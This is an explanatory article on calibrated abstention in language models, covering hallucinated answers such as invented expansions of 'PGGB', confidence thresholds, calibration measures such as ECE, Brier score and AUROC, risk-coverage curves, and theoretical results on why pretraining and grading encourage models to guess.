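# Calibrated abstention: when question-answering agents should decline to answer from memory

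## Answering from memory and the option to decline

Calibrated abstention means that a question-answering system declines a question, for example by replying "I don't know", when its chance of answering correctly is too low, and answers otherwise. Abstention is calibrated when the system declines more readily the more likely it is to be wrong. The subject mainly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they answer without a document or a search engine. A model must then rely on what it learned in training, and it can produce a fluent sentence on almost any topic whether or not the sentence is true.

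In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. None searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters.

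PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in British film and television production. It can also stand for the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues presented in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). A person who had heard of neither would probably have said so, or asked where the letters came from.

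Researchers call such plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations. These answers tend to change between attempts or versions of a model. Horokh and Rizzo's MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), record that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 expanded PGGB as the nonexistent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" and also as the name of a gas and electricity company whose abbreviation is PG&E. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for one researcher's birthday.

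### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Horokh and Rizzo likewise describe a basic chatbot as a next-word predictor applied repeatedly. Later training shapes the model's replies, partly to reduce falsehoods.

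A model that has written "PGGB stands for" is likely to continue with a capitalised word beginning with P, then one beginning with G, and can go on to produce a complete, grammatical expansion. Nothing in this process looks up the answer or requires the phrase to name a real thing. The model can also generate "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that next-word training and the usual ways of grading models both favour guessing.

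If a model does get PGGB right without searching, the answer must come from its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the training text. Parametric memory is what a model can recall from those weights, without search or supplied text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this task "closed-book question answering", after exams taken without books. They trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion weights, to answer quiz questions and web queries from the question alone, without the documents that came with the question sets. The largest versions competed well with systems that looked answers up. But T5 could not show a source for its answers, as systems that retrieve text usually can. When unsure, it made up realistic-looking answers, and its training did not guarantee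 that it would learn any particular fact.

When a document is available, anyone can check an answer against the text. If a user pastes in the guild's own description of itself and asks what PGGB stands for, a person can check whether the model's expansion appears there, and a second program can do this about as well. Closed-book answering removes this check. If the model answers "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from memory, nothing in the conversation can confirm or refute it, and the user, who presumably asked because they did not know, is badly placed to notice the mistake. Any evidence about the answer's reliability has to come from the model itself. Asking the same question repeatedly can supply some, because if the model gives three different birthdays for one man, at least two of them are wrong.

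A model may seem not to know a fact because the fact is missing from its weights or because the weights hold it in a form that the question fails to bring out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked questions without the passage, in several wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but frontier models of this class still failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when they did not write out their reasoning before answering.

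Facts from Wikipedia are close to a best case for storage, so the first of those figures probably overstates how much the models store of rarer material. The gap between storage and recall matters more here. A model can fail to recall a fact stored in its weights, then answer correctly when the question is reworded. The decision to decline should therefore depend on an estimate of whether the answer the model is about to give is right, rather than whether the fact is stored in its weights.

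### Reasons for declining

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) group the reasons for declining by whether the obstacle lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate each with a pair of requests that differ in one detail. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" settles it. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" has no answer because the book is invented, whereas the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. A model should refuse, on safety grounds, to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, but has no such reason to refuse one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

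Declining a disallowed request is a policy refusal, which is unrelated to whether the model could answer. A model may withhold a good account of lock-picking that is stored in its weights. Policy refusal and abstention can look identical, because "I can't help with that" serves for both. In *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish abstention from refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright, and concentrate on questions that have no definite answer.

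A question may be unanswerable as asked because it has no agreed answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, or leaves out a detail that the answer requires. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. Nobody can calculate the dose without the dog's weight. Their list also includes questions about events after the model's training, which fit a little awkwardly because nothing is wrong with the question and a model with more recent information could answer it.

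The reason for declining determines what should happen next. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, point out that a model should ask for clarification when a question is missing a detail, but use a tool such as a search engine when the question is beyond its knowledge. Neither the user nor the program that called the model can tell from a bare "I don't know" which is needed. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, makes a related distinction between giving a wrong answer to an answerable question and answering a question that should not have an answer. A system that relies on a single confidence score treats these two errors as one problem.

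The categories can overlap. *Starlight Reverie* is an invented title, so the question about its author has a false premise and also falls outside the model's knowledge. A model with no information about the title has no obvious way to tell an invented book from an obscure one, so the accurate reply is "I don't recognise that title." "There is no such novel" is a claim about the world, and may be false. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that combine parametric memory with retrieved text, does not count an unsupported denial that something exists as an admission of ignorance, and counts it as a wrong answer if the thing does exist.

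PGGB is also a mixed case. It has at least two real meanings, so the question about it is underspecified. But ChatGPT's reply began by noting that the letters can stand for different things and then gave a made-up meaning, so the ambiguity does not explain the chatbots' errors.

Calibrated abstention, like the rest of this discussion, mainly concerns missing knowledge. The questions are clear, permissible and answerable, but a particular model may still get them wrong. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage selective answering, likewise uses only questions with verifiable answers. The task is to withhold draft answers that are likely to be wrong while letting through as many correct ones as possible.

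### Three outcomes and two ways to fail

A system asked such a question can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline. Kalai and colleagues call this scheme deliberately simple, and some real replies don't fit neatly into it. For example, "I can't say for certain, but it may be the Production Guild" is partly an answer and partly an abstention. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum, which allows for such replies, but a tester who wants to count outcomes has to assign each reply to one category.

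Scoring answers also takes care. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that an automatic comparison with the answer key had marked wrong, and judged only 62 percent of them truly wrong. The others said the right thing in different words, gave a correct answer that the key lacked, or responded to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when the question was asked or which article it was about.

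A system can fail by stating a falsehood as though it were certain (confident error) or by declining questions it would have answered correctly (over-abstention). Reducing either failure alone is trivial. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, as Horokh and Rizzo observe, but it is useless. Its score serves as the always-abstain baseline for judging other systems. If a system scores below that baseline, its wrong answers lose more points than its right answers gain under the scoring rule in use.

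Over-abstention is the harder failure to detect, because a declined question leaves no answer to check. To measure it, a tester has to make the model answer anyway and count how many of the withheld answers were right. Itai and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. That share includes questions the model would have got wrong, where declining was the better choice.

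### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A question-answering system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. The standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues also use, is with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. Likewise, about 70 percent of the answers the system gives with 70 percent confidence should be right.

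To decide when to decline, a question-answering system needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well its confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster could announce a 30 percent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a system that gave every answer the same score would have no basis for declining one question and answering another.

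Two further quantities describe a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and the other answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. On a test of 10,000 questions, these two models and a system that always declines would produce the following counts.

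| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 495 | 5 | 9,500 | 5% | 1% |
| Bold model | 7,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 80% | 10% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% | undefined |

The cautious model makes 5 errors and the bold model makes 800, but the bold model also gives more than fourteen times as many right answers. These counts don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline. If the bold model answered only the 500 questions it was most confident about, it might match the cautious model's 99 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at the same coverage. They also note that a system can reduce its errors by withholding answers at random. On average, this leaves selective risk unchanged.

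### From question to score

In the simplest arrangement, the model drafts an answer and some method estimates the probability that the draft is right. The system compares this estimate with a confidence threshold, above which answering is better than declining. It releases the draft if the estimate is higher and declines if it is lower. A tester then scores the outcome as right, wrong or declined. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less damage than an invented elevator capacity limit.

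Suppose a model drafts the correct answer, "Production Guild of Great Britain", with an estimated 40 percent chance of being right. The system answers if the threshold is 30 percent but declines if it is 50 percent, in which case a tester who can see the draft records over-abstention. If the draft is instead the wrong answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the estimate is 95 percent, even a strict threshold of 90 percent would let it through. The problem is the estimate, and raising the threshold is a poor remedy because a threshold high enough to stop this draft would also stop many correct ones.

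Either a separate component or the model itself can decide whether to answer. A separate component, called a gate, holds the drafted answer and then releases it, withholds it or sends the question for search. Its operator can raise or lower the threshold without changing the model. Alternatively, the model can be trained to write "I don't know" itself. Such a model need not produce an explicit confidence estimate, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each model trained this way has its own rate of answering, which is hard to change afterwards. When its confidence is low, an agent that can search or ask the user questions could instead look up the initials, or ask whether they came from a film set or a genetics paper.

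## When declining is the better choice, and how calibration is measured

To calculate the right confidence threshold, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a drafted answer has a probability p of being right, releasing it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. The expected score for answering is therefore

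p − (1 − p) × L

Declining always scores 0, so answering is the better choice when this expression is above 0. Rearranging gives p × (1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Without a penalty, the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50 percent, a penalty of 3 to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 percent.

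An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for an error. Answering has an expected score of p and declining scores t, so answering is again the better choice when p exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes differ only in scale, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). They find the reward version easier to explain. If declining earns 75 percent credit, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

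The rule is much older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow published a version in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. Chow's machine works out how probable each candidate character is and rejects the pattern, for example for inspection by a person, if even the likeliest candidate falls below a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Putting in L, 0 and −1 for these costs gives L/(1 + L), the threshold above. (Chow's own symbol t stands for the cost of rejecting, which is 1 minus the threshold here.)

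Chow calls the rule optimal because no other rule rejects fewer patterns at the same error rate. The rule also limits selective risk. If every released answer has at least a 75 percent chance of being right, on average no more than 25 percent of them are wrong. Both results assume that the machine has the true probabilities.

### Five questions and one mistaken belief

Suppose a model drafts answers to five questions, with chances of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being right. The table gives the expected points for answering each question under four penalties.

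| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8 |
| **Answer all five** | 2.85 | 0.7 | −3.6 | −16.5 |
| **Answer only above the threshold** | 2.85 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The model's knowledge is the same in each column, but the best policy changes with the penalty L. With no penalty, the model should answer everything. At L = 1 it should answer three questions, for an expected 1.7 points against 0.7 for answering all five. At L = 3 it should answer two, for an expected 1.0 points against −3.6, a much larger difference.

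Suppose the model is overconfident about the third question and puts its chance of being right at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. At L = 1 the mistake does no harm, because both numbers are above 0.5. At L = 3 the model answers when it should decline. It expects to gain 0.6 points from that answer but on average loses 0.6, so its total falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

A mistaken estimate therefore loses points only if it moves an answer across the threshold. A model that mistook the 0.6 for 0.7 would lose no points at L = 3. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* makes the same point about Chow's rule: if the cut-off is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

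When the estimates are wrong, L/(1 + L) may no longer be the best threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability (2000)* shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. In the example, an operator who raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 would block the overrated answer and raise the expected total from 0.4 to 0.8. The total would stay below 1.0 because the higher threshold would also block the good answer that has a 0.8 chance of being correct. No single threshold can bring the total to 1.0, because the model now ranks a worse answer above a better one.

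### The risk-coverage curve

The threshold formula needs a value for L, which sometimes nobody can supply. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) mentions an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where sensible costs are hard to set. A tester can instead show how the system performs at every threshold. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term selective classification for systems that may decline, and calls the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off.

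To draw a risk-coverage curve, the tester has the system draft an answer to every question, sorts the drafts by confidence, then gradually lowers the threshold, recording the coverage and selective risk at each step. The next table shows the results for the five questions, using expected errors, first with the true ranking and then with the 0.6 mistaken for 0.9.

| Coverage | Selective risk, true ranking | Selective risk, mistaken ranking |
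|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 80% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 43% |

The curves differ only at 40 percent coverage, where the mistaken ranking releases the overrated answer in place of a better one. Each curve depends only on the order of the drafts, so Geifman and El-Yaniv ask only that a confidence score rank answers well, whether or not its values are true probabilities. They compared two scores for choosing which photographs a network should label. When the network labelled 60 percent of the photographs, about 10 percent of its labels were wrong if the score was the probability of its top label. More than 20 percent were wrong if the score was based on how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

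*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two separate problems that an operator can use the curve to solve. The operator can fix the highest acceptable risk and find the greatest coverage that stays within it, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. Both require a system with an adjustable threshold. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a system learns to predict and to decline together, changing how often it declines can require retraining. A language model trained to write "I don't know" itself may therefore give a tester only one point on the curve.

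A simple formula links coverage and selective risk to the score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the earlier scale divided by 1 + L. In these units every answer costs a stake of t, and a right answer pays back 1. The average score per question, which they call utility, is therefore

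utility = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

At t = 0.75, the best policy for the five questions answers 40 percent of them with an expected accuracy of 87.5 percent. Its utility is 0.4 × (0.875 − 0.75) = 0.05 per question. Multiplying this by five questions and by 1 + L = 4 gives the 1.0 points found earlier.

The formula also gives a quick test of whether a system is worth using. If the accuracy of its answers is below t, its score is negative, and answering more questions at that accuracy lowers the score further. A system with accuracy above t may still answer too often. Answering three of the five questions gives an expected accuracy of 78 percent, above the 75 percent threshold, but earns only 0.4 points, while answering just the two strong ones earns 1.0. The weak third answer lowers the score, but the two strong answers keep the average accuracy above the threshold.

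### Three measures of a confidence score

Testers also examine confidence scores directly, before applying a threshold to decide whether the model should answer. For example, a model might give ten answers, five with 90 percent confidence and five with 60 percent. Four of the 90 percent answers are right, but only one of the 60 percent answers is.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The tester groups answers with similar confidence into bins, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90 percent confidence and 80 percent of them are right, a gap of 0.1. The other half have 60 percent confidence and 20 percent of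 them are right, a gap of 0.4. The ECE is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90 percent, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60 percent, they contribute 0.16 and 0.36. The ten contributions add up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability, so the measure can also be used as a training reward.

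**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer does in 1, and the two tie in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives about 0.5.

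The following table compares this model's confidence with three other ways of scoring the same ten answers. The last two columns give the total points from answering whenever the stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Points at L = 1 | Points at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (one right) | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
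| The same groups, restated as 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% on the five right, 90% on the five wrong | 0.475 | 0.406 | 1 | 0 | −10 |

The model that gives 50 percent to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose which answers to release. The model in the last row has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score, yet it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. It releases all ten answers under the standard thresholds and loses 10 points at L = 3. With a threshold of 92 percent, it would release only the five right answers and score 5.

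Restating confidences of 90 and 60 percent as 80 and 20 percent keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. But it raises the score by 3 points at L = 1, because the five weak answers now fall below the 50 percent threshold and the system declines to give them. Discrimination determines which combinations of risk and coverage a system can reach, while calibration determines whether setting the threshold at t = L/(1 + L) leads to a good one.

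Terven and colleagues found the same effect in a real model, Qwen3-14B, on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They asked the model whether its own draft answer was correct and released the draft if the probability it gave to "True" was above a threshold, using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They then used 500 other questions to convert these raw scores into more accurate probabilities without changing their order. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. Average coverage across the two thresholds dropped from 71 to 20 percent, and average utility rose from −0.075 to 0.024. The gain came from answering less often, since the original system had answered far too often and recalibration did not make the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

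### What each measure hides

Calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0 percent confidence has a calibration error of 0. One that always answers correctly with 0 percent confidence never hallucinates but has the maximum error. Calibration error also depends on how confidence levels are binned. The last model in the table has an ECE of 0.475 if 90 and 95 percent fall into separate bins, but 0.425 if they share one, because part of the error then cancels out.

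The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so you can't tell from it alone which of them changed. In the table, the original model's Brier score is 0.245, barely better than the constant model's 0.25, even though only the original model's confidence scores can be used to select answers.

AUROC ignores the confidence values and does not show how often the model is right. Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer to judge Qwen's answers and tested it on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Its AUROC was 0.787, slightly above the 0.779 that Qwen's own scores reached on TriviaQA. Yet the utility was negative on NQ-Open and positive on TriviaQA. Qwen was right much less often on NQ-Open, and the researchers had fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA, so similar ranking quality led to worse decisions.

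Selective risk means little without coverage and the number of released answers. At a threshold of 0.85, the system that used Qwen's own recalibrated scores had a selective risk of 0 percent on TriviaQA, where it released two answers, and 100 percent on NQ-Open, where it released one. The trained scorer had a higher selective risk on TriviaQA, 11.3 percent, but it released about 418 answers and had higher utility.

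Some summary measures include an implicit error penalty. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one, the share of cases in which a system either releases a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Releasing a wrong answer forfeits one point, the same as withholding a right one, which amounts to setting L = 1. A tester who uses this measure for medical questions is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right answer does good.

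### The always-abstain baseline

A system that knew its true probabilities and followed the threshold rule could never have a negative expected score, because it would answer only when it expected to gain. A clearly negative score on a large test is therefore a sign of overconfidence, if the marking is sound. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each question. All four scored above 0 at L = 1 but below 0 at L = 3 and L = 9, where each would have done better by declining every question.

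Comparisons between systems can hide this kind of failure. On NQ-Open, the scorer that Terven and colleagues trained raised average utility by 0.019, from −0.031 to −0.012, which is about as large as the gain on TriviaQA. But every system they tested on NQ-Open averaged below 0, the utility of always declining. Marking errors may explain part of the shortfall, since the automatic comparison with the answer key rejected some correct answers. After a partial human review, the scorer's average rose to −0.004, too close to 0 to say whether it was better or worse than always declining.

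When a test rewards abstention instead of penalising errors, the baseline is easy to overlook because always declining scores the threshold t instead of 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a system that averages 0.70 does worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, even though 0.70 looks like a respectable score.

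## Why language models guess when they do not know

Developers build a chatbot in stages, several of which encourage guessing. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example replies and then rewarding the kinds of reply that people or automatic graders prefer. Throughout, they use test scores to choose data, methods and versions.

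### Writing valid text and recognising it

Some falsehoods come from the training text, which contains mistakes and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true. They connect generating valid text with a second task, "Is-It-Valid", which is to decide whether a given statement is valid or an error. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is above a cut-off, and as an error otherwise.

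Their Theorem 1 says that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors among all plausible texts. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
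- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts that it rates above the cut-off and how often the training source produces those same texts.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there, which gives the factor of 2. If the model rejects valid text, that text is below the cut-off. A calibrated model generates text from below the cut-off about as often as the source does. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of its output from below the cut-off must be errors.

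Suppose the training text omits one person's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates an equal chance. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73 percent to two decimal places.

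A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, since the theorem counts abstentions as valid. The theorem allows this because ordinary text rarely says "I don't know", so the model's δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 0 or below. Pretraining discourages a large δ because it adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. If a model generated its high-probability texts too often or too seldom, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would improve the fit. A model that already fits the training text well should therefore have a small δ.

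### Facts that appear once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and model them as questions whose correct answers are chosen at random, independently of each other. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Theorem 3 says that, with at least 99 percent probability,

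err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Forty famous people account for 800 of them, at 20 mentions each, and the other 200 statements concern 200 people who appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. (Of the 240 people, 200 appear once, but the rate in the theorem is a share of statements, not people.) The theorem's main result is that a base model trained on text like this should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

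The model could have memorised all 200 birthdays that appeared once. Its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and the number of birthdays that appeared once gives an estimate of how common those people are. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it concerns somebody the other 999 do not mention. The next statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so it too has about a 20 percent chance of concerning somebody new. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and will almost always be wrong.

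The other terms matter unless the collection is very large. With 1,000 statements, the third term is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 percent with a million statements and 19 percent with a billion.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible, by describing a calibrated system whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate. The system memorises every answer in the training text. For a question the text never answers, it abstains as often as the source does on that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. This explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A system that imitates the text learns how often writers admit ignorance, which has little to do with what the system itself does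 not know.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result extends a theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which showed that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once in training, minus miscalibration and some small terms. That theorem did not include prompts or an option to abstain. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by varying how often facts were repeated in the training data. They first used very simple models that predict each item from the previous one, trained on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay well below the share of facts seen once.

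Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small version of the Google model described earlier, on invented biographies, about 28 percent of which appeared only once. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, in which a larger δ lowers the bound. But late repetition made hallucination worse in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. In those models, repetition reduced hallucination only at the start of training, by 8 to 10 percent. The experiments support the general relationship, but in models far smaller than current ones, and its exact strength varied between kinds of model.

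Other researchers have questioned the assumptions of the 2024 theorem, which treats all statements missing from the training data as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under this assumption a model has almost no chance of producing a new truth, whereas in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and found that data with more one-off facts led to more correct discoveries. If half of the plausible new ideas are true, a model that proposes them can expect one discovery for each falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2024 bound becomes uninformative when the training collection is large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoided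 this with a further assumption about how probable the unseen statements are. Neither criticism matters much for birthdays, which have no pattern to find, but both limit what can be inferred from the singleton rate about facts that have some structure.

Theorem 3 assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. They also acknowledge that facts seen only once in training do not explain a well-known kind of hallucination, the invented book or article. Authors publicise their work, so a real title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, and few titles should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since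 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. OpenAI's 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each of the ten times it was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

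The singleton bound constrains only models that stay close to the distribution of their training text. The preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". In a talk on the OpenAI work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had all been post-trained when they invented meanings for PGGB, so pretraining can explain how the guessing began but not why it persisted.

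### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning trains a base model on examples of good replies, written by people or other models. Some of these replies state facts the model does not know. Researchers had long suspected that training on such replies teaches the model to make things up.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this question on a version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers asked the base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When the researchers stopped training early, the unknown facts did little harm. When they trained until the model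 could reproduce every example, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

Of the test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, the model got only 56 percent right after long training on facts it did not know alone, compared with 98 percent after equally long training on facts it knew well.

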